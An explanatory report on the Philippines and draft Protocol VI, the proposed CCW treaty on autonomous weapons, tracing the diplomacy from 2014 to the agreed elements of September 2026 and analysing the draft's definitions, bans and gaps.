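# The Philippines and the draft treaty on autonomous weapons (Protocol VI)

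## How did the Philippines come to propose a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Draft Protocol VI is a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons. The Philippines and ten other states submitted it in 2022 to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW has five protocols, so this would be the sixth. The United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) lists the other sponsors as Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. None of the eleven states is a major military power. The Philippines had said little in public about autonomous weapons before 2021.

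### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Suppose soldiers load a small armed aircraft with a profile of a tank, such as its heat pattern, shape and perhaps engine sound, and launch it over a valley. The aircraft circles, compares its sensor readings with the profile, and dives on the first match. The soldiers chose the valley, the profile and the hour, but not the specific target. If the match is actually a farmer's tractor, there may be nobody watching who could call off the attack.

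A remotely piloted drone can carry the same camera and warhead as an autonomous weapon, but a pilot, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watches the video and decides whether to fire at the target. Human Rights Watch (2021), an advocacy organisation that wants a treaty, also classifies a system as autonomous if sensor processing, rather than a person, determines what is attacked.

UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but states disagree about the word "lethal". India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it in 2021, according to *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun, 2022), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most delegations wanted a wider scope, since a weapon that does not kill can still violate international humanitarian law. This law governs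 armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

### How the convention makes rules

The CCW itself contains general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in its protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

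Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Costa Rica and Panama, have long pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 as a pre-emptive ban. As Human Rights Watch notes, states disagreed then about whether existing law already dealt with such lasers, much as they now disagree about autonomous weapons.

States that have joined the convention are called High Contracting Parties. There were 125 in 2021 and there are 128 now. They meet every year to make decisions, and every five years they hold a larger Review Conference. If a subject needs longer discussion, they can set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which in the case of autonomous weapons is open to every party. The parties give the group a mandate, a short text that sets what it may discuss and produce, and the group reports back to them.

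All of these bodies work by consensus, which means they adopt a decision only when no party objects. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) criticizes this rule for letting a single state block what a majority wants. One objection can stop a new protocol when the parties decide whether to open negotiations, when the negotiators try to agree on a text, or when the parties decide whether to adopt it.

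The forum is attractive because it includes the six countries that Human Rights Watch counted as the heaviest investors in autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all sent delegations to the 2021 talks.

### The talks from 2014 to 2020

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) describes the 2014 meeting as the first multilateral meeting on the subject. Attendance rose from 87 states to 94, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The Fifth Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that states negotiate a legally binding instrument. Russia and the United States opposed the idea and were still calling it "premature"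 a year later.

All the parties could accept a list of guiding principles, which they adopted in 2018 and extended to eleven in 2019. Among other things, the principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for their use, and that lawful use calls for some human-machine interaction, though they don't specify its type or degree. The principles largely restate existing law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Sri Lanka argued in 2020 that nobody had meant them to serve as the regulatory framework.

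In 2019 the parties also set a deadline. The expert group would meet for 20 days over two years and give the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 its recommendations on a "normative and operational framework", which could cover anything from a treaty to a code of conduct. The pandemic disrupted the timetable. Delegates from 56 states met in September 2020, some of them online, but Russia did not take part and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status". Human Rights Watch reports that this dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the annual meeting of parties that November, and that the parties did not agree on a programme of work until April 2021.

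The Philippines attended the meetings from 2016 to 2019 but was a quiet participant, and there is little public record of what it said. In April 2016, according to Human Rights Watch, it supported further talks and suggested that they consider how to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. It also described new technologies as "an immense challenge to the disarmament community". By 2020 thirty countries had called for a ban, but the Philippines was not one of them. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had asked for a binding instrument several times since 2018, but the position of a bloc of some 125 states is weak evidence of any one member's view.

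The government's notices from 2014 and 2016 suggest that it was focused on other weapons. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines reiterates its commitments to implement Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014) is about mines and booby traps. In April 2016 the Philippine mission in Geneva briefed other states on its work against improvised explosive devices. The department's notice of the briefing, *PHL briefs CCW states on its work on IEDs*, mentions the session on autonomous weapons as one of three meetings that month. The department's *The Philippines highlights recent efforts to implement the Convention* (2016) records that an army colonel spoke for the country at the Fifth Review Conference about landmines and unexploded ordnance in Mindanao.

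### From six states to thirteen

The change came in mid-2021, when the Philippines submitted two commentaries for an informal online exchange that the expert group held in June, one in its own name and one jointly with partners. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), an archive kept by a disarmament programme, files the joint paper under Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. The list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, adds Peru. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021) also describes a group that grew from five members to six, so Peru probably signed slightly later. Bruun counts six members from the start and credits all of them with the initiative.

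For most of these states, the paper continued an existing policy. Costa Rica, Panama and Peru had each called for a ban in 2016, and Sierra Leone had expressed interest in a binding instrument. For the Philippines, the paper was a significant step beyond the country's earlier support for more talks.

It is hard to say what prompted the proposal. Nonviolence International Southeast Asia's *Philippines LAWS Primer* (2021) set out the issue for Philippine policymakers, including the relevant national laws. This shows that campaigners were lobbying the government, but not that the lobbying changed its policy.

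The group grew during the formal sessions. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), together with the membership Bruun gives for December, show this growth almost day by day.

| Date in 2021 | Members | New since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June | 6 | Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Sierra Leone, Uruguay |
| 3 August | 8 | El Salvador, Palestine |
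| 5 August | 9 | Argentina |
| 13 August | 10 | Ecuador |
| 2 December | 11 | Nigeria |
| 13 December | 13 | Guatemala, Kazakhstan |

Diplomats called it the Group of 10, then 11, then 13. Eight of the thirteen members had been on the 2020 list of countries calling for a ban, while Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay had not. Eight members were from Latin America, and the Philippines was the only one from Southeast Asia. The group wanted a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require meaningful human control over the rest.

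The speaker lists suggest that the Philippines was a founder of the group and often spoke for it, but not that it led the group. It delivered the joint statement on the opening day, 3 August, and spoke for the group again on 30 September and 3 December. Other members also spoke on the group's behalf, including Nigeria, Peru, Argentina and Costa Rica, all on 6 December.

### Why the 2021 sessions produced no recommendations

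The expert group met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the meetings. The central dispute was still whether existing humanitarian law is sufficient. India, Russia and the United States said that it is. The Philippines answered in September that existing norms were "ill-equipped" for the changing nature of warfare. Portugal then suggested a non-binding compendium of the rules already in force, and several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Human Rights Watch reports that the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction".

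Bruun found growing support during the year for a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. But delegations could not agree which weapons belonged in which tier, or whether the result should be legally binding.

Pecsteen's draft report proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration recording the progress so far, and then give the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration went too far and wanted it confined to language that states had already agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico objected that a declaration that only repeated the guiding principles would not be enough.

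The United States and others worried that the word "instrument" pointed towards a treaty, while the Group of 11 openly asked for a mandate to negotiate one. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

Pecsteen urged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", but they did not. On 8 December the group adopted a report of a few minimal paragraphs, which stated that "no consensus was reached" and contained no recommendation on a future mandate. The substance of the year's work appeared in a summary that Pecsteen issued on the chair's sole responsibility.

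Many delegations regarded Russia as the main obstacle, according to Bruun. Boulanin's chapter in the next edition of the same yearbook, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, also names India and Cuba. Unlike the other two, Cuba had been demanding a ban since 2014, so opposing the chair's text evidently didn't mean opposing a treaty.

### The Sixth Review Conference and the 2022 mandate

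The question of a mandate was still unresolved when the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 13 December. The Philippines spoke twice that day, first on the expert group's report and then in the general exchange of views, and again on 14 December in one of the conference's two main committees. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists the speakers in order but does not record what they said, so the Philippine position that week has to be inferred. The best guide is its group's position less than two weeks earlier, when Sierra Leone, speaking for the then eleven members, argued for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

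The conference did not grant a negotiating mandate. On 16 December, Acheson (2021) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12* that closed-door consultations had produced a compromise text without one. The conference adopted the text and closed the next day. In *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021), Human Rights Watch accused major military powers of thwarting a majority.

At the last session, sixteen states, most of them European, complained about how others had used the consensus rule. They said that a state that invokes a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom". No member of the Group of 13 signed that statement, and Uruguay made separate closing remarks on the group's behalf.

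The new mandate gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had asked for 15 or 20. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" on autonomous weapons. Boulanin judges that the mandate mainly renewed the previous one with minor adjustments and was a major disappointment for most delegations.

The mandate's wording did, however, help states that wanted a protocol. It invited proposals and directed the group to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". The Philippines and nine partners quoted that passage at the head of the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). A state could now table a complete draft treaty and cite the mandate as its authority, although a single objection could still stop the group from endorsing the draft. Eleven of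 the thirteen members, all except Palestine and Peru, put their names to such a draft.

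## What would draft Protocol VI require?

The three-page draft has seven articles. It would ban some autonomous weapons, require meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomous functions, and commit its parties to weapons reviews, security measures and annual reports.

Records differ on how many states sponsored the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a July 2022 working paper from eight states. The official document, dated 9 August, adds El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to eleven. In a 2024 United Nations compilation of national views, the sponsors wrote that thirteen delegations had proposed the draft, but that figure includes members of the group that did not sign it.

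### Scope and definitions

Article 1 applies the protocol to "all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapon systems", which is the expert group's phrase without the word "lethal". The sponsors' Roadmap of March 2022 treats lethality as depending on how someone uses a weapon.

The word "emerging" is harder to interpret. Delegations understand "emerging technologies" differently, according to Anand and Puscas (2023) in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an operator's command. These guns fit the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, but a navy could argue that the protocol doesn't cover them because they are too old to be an emerging technology.

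Article 1 also protects peaceful uses of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. Argentina, one of the sponsors, went further in 2024 and asked that no measure limit a state's right to develop, acquire, transfer or use autonomous technologies. Its request left out the word "peaceful".

Under Article 2, a weapon is autonomous if it has autonomy in the functions of "selecting, targeting, and engaging to apply force without human intervention". The article then defines meaningful human control in one long sentence, which has four parts:

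- People apply enough judgement to the decision to use a weapon that they remain responsible and accountable for it, and keep the use of force proportionate.
- Operators can "effectively supervise" the weapon.
- They can intervene as necessary, either to direct the weapon or to prevent it from doing something.
- They can deactivate the weapon, or abort its operation altogether.

All four seem necessary for meaningful human control. A commander who thinks hard before launching a weapon that nobody can recall lacks it, and so does an operator who has an abort button but cannot see what the weapon is about to hit. The draft calls this standard a "threshold" but sets no measure for it, such as a minimum reaction time or a maximum number of weapons per operator. This was probably deliberate, since the United Nations text of the Roadmap describes human control as "context-based" and "situation-dependent".

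The draft defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without human intervention", but its definition of meaningful human control requires intervention. These definitions only make sense together if "intervention" has two meanings, so that the weapon needs no human action to attack but a human can still step in and stop it. Otherwise, no autonomous weapon could ever be under meaningful human control.

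### What Article 3 bans

Section 1 of Article 3 prohibits states from developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring or using certain autonomous weapons. This list is longer than those in most other proposals of the time. According to Anand and Puscas, the Russian paper discussed prohibitions only in connection with use.

The section sets two conditions. The first is that the weapon's autonomous functions are "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control". The second is that its use does not comply with the principles of humanitarian law or with "the dictates of public conscience". This second condition includes weapons that cannot tell civilians from combatants, or active combatants from those who are wounded or surrendering, as well as weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering.

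Section 1 joins the two conditions with "and", so read literally, it bans a weapon only if the weapon meets both. The ban would not cover a weapon that attacks without any human control if its use complied with humanitarian law and public conscience. It would also not cover an indiscriminate weapon under close human control, although existing law already forbids its use.

The sponsors almost certainly meant the conditions as separate prohibitions, despite the "and" between them. When the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2022) announced the draft, it described a ban on weapons that humans cannot control and said the ban "also covers" weapons that violate humanitarian law. In 2024 the sponsors wrote of rules for weapons "without meaningful human control or in the absence of compliance with international law". Anand and Puscas, who had no stake in the text, also treat the conditions as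 separate prohibitions and do not remark on the "and".

The wording is still hard to dismiss, because it joins two conditions with "and" after the word "if", which normally means that both have to hold. The corresponding paragraph of the Roadmap has the same structure, so this was not a last-minute mistake.

The reference to public conscience might close the gap. It comes from the Martens Clause, a rule of humanitarian law that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch argues that surveys and the views of religious leaders, Nobel laureates and AI experts show that public conscience opposes weapons that kill without human control. If that is right, every weapon that meets the control condition also meets the law condition, so joining the two with "and" does not narrow the ban.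 But the draft contains no test of what public conscience demands, and a government that wanted to keep such a weapon would be unlikely to agree that public conscience opposes it.

The law condition is also an awkward test for a ban on development. The draft uses the words "does not comply" with humanitarian law, which depends on when and where someone uses the weapon, and a weapon still being designed has not been used. The Roadmap would have banned weapons whose use "cannot comply", a test of the weapon itself.

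Section 2 covers much of what Section 1 misses. It requires each party to take measures that keep "any weapon system incorporating autonomy" under meaningful human control throughout its life, for example through remote or controlled deactivation. A state that fielded an uncontrollable weapon would therefore breach Section 2 even if the weapon fell outside Section 1. However, Section 1 forbids possession and transfer outright, while Section 2 requires "measures", which a state might claim to have taken.

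Together, Sections 1 and 2 of the draft would roughly ban systems without meaningful human control and regulate the rest, which is broadly what the sponsors intended. The draft is often summarized this way, but the summary overstates the ban as worded in Section 1. It also understates Section 2, which covers every weapon with autonomy, including those that are not "autonomous weapon systems" under Article 2.

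The other three sections of Article 3 are brief. States must keep weapons from relying on data that could reinforce social prejudices, such as those about race and gender. According to Human Rights Watch, the sponsors reasoned in 2021 that programmers' experience and upbringing influence their algorithms. States must also ensure that weapons cause no lasting environmental damage, which the Roadmap did not require. Finally, they must write rules for registering, tracking and analysing autonomous weapons, so that they can hold the chain of command and the manufacturers to account.

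### Reviews, security and reports

Article 4 would require each party to review weapons under development for compliance with international law. Many states already have a similar duty under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The draft would also require a review when a modification changes a weapon's effects or use, "including as a result of self-learning process". A weapon that keeps learning after an army buys it might therefore need several reviews.

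Parties must also be transparent about "all aspects" of how they develop autonomous weapons. Article 4 makes an exception for national security and commercial secrets, but only in a separate section on bringing different disciplines into research. A military power would probably insist on moving that exception to the transparency clause. Under another section, states "shall" share good practices "on a voluntary basis", so it is unclear whether they have to share anything.

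Article 5 requires states to assess and reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, secure it physically, protect it against hacking and false data, and keep it away from terrorists and other unauthorised users. It also calls for regular training in risk mitigation but does not specify who should provide or pay for it.

Article 6 would require each party to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under its jurisdiction or control, by passing laws if necessary. States would settle questions of interpretation by consulting each other, directly or through the UN Secretary-General. A footnote adds that the article has no bearing on territorial disputes.

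Article 7 would create an annual conference of the parties. Before each conference, every party would send the Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, a report on its own compliance, and the unit would circulate it to the other parties. The parties could also add a technical annex and update it regularly.

### One munition in two designs

The small armed aircraft described earlier, with its stored profile of a tank, is what armies call a loitering munition. A manufacturer might offer two versions. The supervised version sends video to an operator, notifies the operator of each target 30 seconds before it attacks, and turns away if the operator presses a button. The fire-and-forget version has no radio link after launch, so nobody can call it back.

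Both are autonomous weapons under Article 2, because they choose a target from sensor data and attack it without waiting for a person. If the operator had to approve every attack, the munition would fall outside that definition, but Section 2 of Article 3 would still apply to it.

The supervised version would probably be lawful if the operator can actually supervise it. An operator with one screen and 30 seconds may well notice that the "tank" is a tractor, but one responsible for forty munitions probably would not, and it is doubtful that such an operator could "effectively supervise" them.

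The fire-and-forget version clearly meets the control condition. If it also confuses tractors with tanks, it meets the law condition, and Article 3 bans it on any reading. If an army restricts its use to desert where the only vehicles belong to an enemy armoured column, that use might comply with humanitarian law. The munition is still illegal on the Philippine mission's reading, because nobody can control it, but on the literal reading Section 1 bans it only if it offends public conscience.

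Section 2 would apply to the munition in either case, since no operator can abort the attack. Article 2 requires that human operators be able to stop the weapon. A timer that destroys the munition after an hour would not give them that ability, even if the manufacturer called it "controlled deactivation".

An enemy can jam the supervised version's radio link. If the munition then breaks off its mission, it makes no unsupervised attack, but if it carries on, it becomes the fire-and-forget version for the rest of its flight. The draft has no rule for a lost link, although one could argue that a munition programmed to carry on was designed for attacks outside human control.

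Both versions would need a legal review, an entry in a national register and protection against hacking. If the software that recognises tanks keeps learning in the field, the state would have to review it again once its behaviour changes.

### How the text changed

If the munition were given the profile of a person carrying a rifle instead of a tank's, both versions would have been illegal under the complete ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the group wanted in 2021. The 2022 draft has no such ban, so the supervised version could be legal.

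According to Human Rights Watch, the 2021 position would also have banned fully autonomous weapons and those "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". One of the group's arguments was that recognising surrender takes an understanding of culture and emotion that sensors cannot capture. The draft's ban on weapons that cannot recognise combatants who are out of the fight partly reflects this argument. If machines can never recognise them, the law condition covers every autonomous weapon that targets people, but that premise could become less true as the technology improves.

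Neither the Roadmap nor the draft gives a reason for dropping the anti-personnel ban. The Roadmap's stated method was to start from points that delegations already shared, and a ban on targeting people was not one of them. Evan Garcia, then the Philippine ambassador in Geneva, said the draft showed a commitment to preventing machines from "reducing humans to mere data sets", but without the ban the supervised munition would still compare a person with a stored profile. Palestine, a member of the group, included a ban on directly targeting humans in a paper of its own in 2023, according to the advocacy organisation Article 36.

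The Roadmap also had a different control condition, which would have banned weapons designed for attacks outside "a responsible chain of human command and control". This test is much easier to pass, because a disciplined army that launches the fire-and-forget munition on a general's orders has a responsible chain of command even though nobody can stop the munition. France and Germany used a similar formula. Article 36 warned in March 2023 that the label "two-tier approach" can hide wide differences between proposals, as it does here.

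Yet the Roadmap was stricter than the draft about what counts as human control. One garbled paragraph appears to mean that a lethal weapon is outside meaningful human control "by definition" if nobody identifies the specific target before activation. The supervised munition would fail that standard too, even with an abort button. The 2022 draft left this paragraph out and made meaningful human control the test for the ban.

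The group submitted a revision in May 2023. UNODA lists Colombia and all thirteen members of the group, including Palestine and Peru, as the revision's fourteen sponsors. Chile and the Dominican Republic had added their support by May 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay belonged to the group in 2021 and sponsored all three later texts.

According to the sponsors' 2024 summary, the revision has a preamble and eight articles because it puts prohibitions and regulations in separate articles. It adds "design" to the list of forbidden acts. It bans weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, including those whose behaviour people cannot predict, explain or trace, which brings back the 2021 concern with predictability. The sponsors describe the ban only in terms of control and say they improved its wording, which suggests that the "and"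 no longer limits it.

The new article on regulations is more concrete than the 2022 draft. It refers to people's ability to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack. The Roadmap had suggested several of these limits as ways to reduce risk. The revision also requires rigorous testing and restricts the complexity of data processing, so that people can understand what the weapon does. Some of the article came from a rival set of draft articles led by the United States.

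| Text | States | What it would ban | Separate ban on anti-personnel systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group position, 2021 | 10 | Fully autonomous, anti-personnel and insufficiently predictable systems | Yes |
| Roadmap, March 2022 | 10 | Systems outside a responsible human chain of command "and" unable to comply with humanitarian law or public conscience | No |
| Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | 11 | Systems outside meaningful human control "and" not complying with humanitarian law or public conscience | No |
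| Revision, May 2023 | 14 | Systems that cannot be used with meaningful human control | None in the sponsors' summary |

### Missing clauses and legal objections

The 2022 draft creates no inspection body, no procedure for investigating complaints, and no penalty for states that break the rules. Parties would report on themselves and discuss the reports once a year. Inspections would be difficult in any case, because the two versions of the munition could look the same from outside and differ only in a radio and some software.

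The draft also has no clause on entry into force, but under Article 5 of the parent convention, a protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have notified their consent to be bound by it.

The most specific legal objection to requirements like these came in 2023, over a text by the expert group's chair that would have required the people responsible for a weapon to be able to interrupt or disable it "where feasible". According to Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the United States and the United Kingdom replied that humanitarian law does not require this and that the rule would set a higher standard than the one for other weapons. The United States also objected to terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" because they do not appear in existing law.

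Austria and Mexico answered that existing law should not be a reason to refuse new requirements, since the convention exists partly to develop the law. The sponsors of Protocol VI had made the same point in their Roadmap. This is a good answer to the claim that a duty to keep weapons interruptible would be new, but it does not settle whether the duty is practical. The 2022 draft is more open to objection on this point than the chair's text because it makes no exception for cases where interruption is not feasible. Many anti-tank missiles guide themselves to a target that a soldier has picked, and the soldier cannot call them back. The draft does not define "autonomy", and if the term covers self-guidance, Section 2 would seem to outlaw these missiles.

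Canada raised a more general doubt in 2024, writing that it was unclear what gaps in the law a treaty would fill. The sponsors' submission to the same United Nations compilation refers to a growing recognition that humanitarian law "does not hold all the answers". Canada's doubt is harder to answer if Section 1 is read literally, because a ban limited to weapons that already do not comply with humanitarian law would add little beyond rules on making, owning and selling them. Section 2 gives the sponsors a stronger reply, because the concept of meaningful human control does not appear in current law, as Brazil, Chile and Mexico pointed out in 2021.

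## What became of the proposal in Geneva?

When the Philippines presented the draft protocol in July 2022, the expert group had lost half of its ten formal meeting days for the year because Russia had refused to let the March session be held formally. The chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, held informal talks that week and online meetings in April and June.

### The rival papers of 2022

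From the start, the sponsors' Roadmap competed with a paper of principles and "good practices" that governments would apply voluntarily. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the paper in March. Australia called it a "realistic deliverable" for the year, according to Acheson's *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward* (2022), and Japan, South Korea and the United States argued that it had the best chance of consensus.

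The Philippines replied that there was no consensus on the vision behind the US-led paper. It suggested that Damico "marry" the two proposals and make clear that a legally binding instrument was the ultimate goal. The point about consensus was fair, since many delegations objected to working on the US-led paper alone, but the Roadmap had no consensus either. Panama objected that it was unclear whose practice the "good practices" would describe, since the states developing autonomous weapons maintained that the weapons did not exist yet.

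France and Germany wanted to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. France also backed the US-led paper because it thought states could adopt a code of conduct that same year. In July, six other European states joined the Franco-German proposal, which would outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Hardly any army would field such a weapon. China's proposed ban was narrower still. It listed five unacceptable features, including indiscriminate killing and the impossibility of switching the weapon off. Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022) reports that China insisted a weapon must have all five to be banned, so one with a working off switch would be allowed.

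### The argument over existing law

Russia said in July that nothing in humanitarian law, human rights or the Martens Clause makes autonomous weapons so unusual that they need their own restrictions. The United Kingdom also thought existing law suitable and proposed a manual on how to apply it. In April it had asked which features of a weapon, apart from its autonomy, would make it automatically unlawful. Whether most weapons are lawful depends on how someone uses them.

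New Zealand responded with the example of the Claymore mine. The Mine Ban Treaty allows soldiers to detonate a Claymore by command but prohibits rigging it to be triggered by a victim, so the treaty restricts how the mine is operated without banning the device. Software can switch a drone between modes in much the same way.

Opponents of a treaty also relied on national weapons reviews to decide which systems are acceptable. Argentina, one of the draft's sponsors, pointed out that countries that make weapons have the expertise to review them, while countries that import them often do not. It argued that detailed treaty rules would bring the reviews closer to a common standard. Austria asked whether a weapon would need a new review if it began to behave differently. Article 4 of the draft answers this question, which existing law leaves to each government.

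In response to the US-led paper, Switzerland said that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The United States then pointed out that non-binding texts have developed humanitarian law before, which is a better argument for voluntary rules than the claim that the law is complete. Its example was the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of good practice on private military companies that Switzerland had launched with the Red Cross.

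### What the July 2022 report kept

The Philippines introduced the draft on 25 July on behalf of its sponsors. It said the group already had enough material to begin negotiations and asked delegations to consider the draft alongside the Roadmap. Delegations had little time to do so. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that the group discussed proposals on 25 and 26 July and spent the rest of the week on the wording of its report.

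That report lists five options, including "legally binding instruments under the framework of the CCW" and, last, that states need no further legal measures. The draft protocol appears only in an annex, as one of ten working papers, and none of its articles appear in the conclusions. The sponsors had wanted the group to recommend negotiations, but it instead recommended another round of talks to "intensify the consideration of proposals", which the parties accepted in November.

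### From competing drafts to "elements"

By the 2023 session, the sponsors' revised Protocol VI was competing with other treaty-style texts. The United States and its partners had written draft articles based on existing humanitarian law, and Palestine had its own paper. None of the three became the basis for the outcome. In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson (2023) describes a final report that did little more than affirm that states must comply with humanitarian law and list vague limits they might choose to impose on themselves. Acheson predicted that the next mandate would be much like the old one, again with ten days of meetings.

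The prediction about the ten days was right, but the mandate did change. In November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could now write provisions, which might end up in a treaty, a political declaration or a manual. It had to take account of existing protocols and the parties' proposals, so it could still draw on the revised Protocol VI. The group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

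Nobody put the draft protocol to a vote. The group never had a mandate to negotiate a protocol, so it did not negotiate the draft as a treaty text. There is no record that the sponsors withdrew it, and they were still describing and defending the revision in 2024. But from that year on, delegations worked on a different document.

### The draft and the rolling text

The new chair of the GGE on LAWS, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a rolling text at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the definition in draft Protocol VI. The text keeps the word "lethal" but includes systems used only to injure people or destroy objects.

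The two documents differ much more in what they ban. The rolling text prohibits the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully, except for a few kept for training and countermeasures. A lack of human control is not a separate ground for a ban, although the sponsors of Protocol VI wanted it to be one.

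The rolling text uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in place of meaningful human control. This is "needed to ensure" compliance with international law, so control is a means of obeying the law, and the amount a weapon needs depends on the circumstances. States "should" secure it through measures such as a responsible chain of command and limits on the targets, duration and area of an attack.

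A self-destruct timer on the loitering munition with no radio link would not satisfy the draft, but it would be enough under the rolling text, which calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. The rolling text is more specific than the draft about other risks, however. For example, a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and states should guard against automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

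Some provisions of the draft have counterparts in the rolling text, including those on biased data, new reviews after modifications and public conscience, but this does not show that the chair took them from the draft. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, records In den Bosch describing the first rolling text as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work, so the draft was at most one source among many. The draft and the rolling text both require states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction", but the convention's 1996 mines protocol contains almost the same words.

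### Growing support, and a shorter text

Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) said that 39 parties and three observer states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By late November, 42 parties and two observers had backed a follow-up paper, the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025). They included France, Germany and nine of the eleven sponsors of Protocol VI (all but Argentina and the Philippines). The paper called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, which probably made the paper easier to sign.

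Brazil delivered an updated statement on behalf of 47 countries at the group's final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) added up individual and joint statements and counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the text, 70 of them parties to the convention. The organisation is the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, but it lists the states it counted. Those states had endorsed versions of the text from before the final session, and the text changed considerably that week.

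The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil regretted the loss of the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. It also regretted losing the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in every earlier version. But the December text did not contain those words, and Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants objected to their absence early in 2026.

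The definition also changed. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the agreed version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The new definition probably doesn't cover a guided anti-tank missile that a soldier fires at a chosen tank, though Section 2 of the draft protocol might have outlawed such a missile. Brazil and the United States described the agreed standard for people's role as "control and human judgement", without the words "context-appropriate".

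| Subject | Draft Protocol VI, 2022 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Agreed elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Selects and engages targets without human intervention | Identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention | Similar, but excludes attacks where a person decides the specific target and timing |
| Prohibitions | Systems outside meaningful human control "and" not complying with humanitarian law or public conscience | Systems that nobody can use lawfully, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | General rules of humanitarian law, with no specific ban on unpredictable systems |
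| Human role | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
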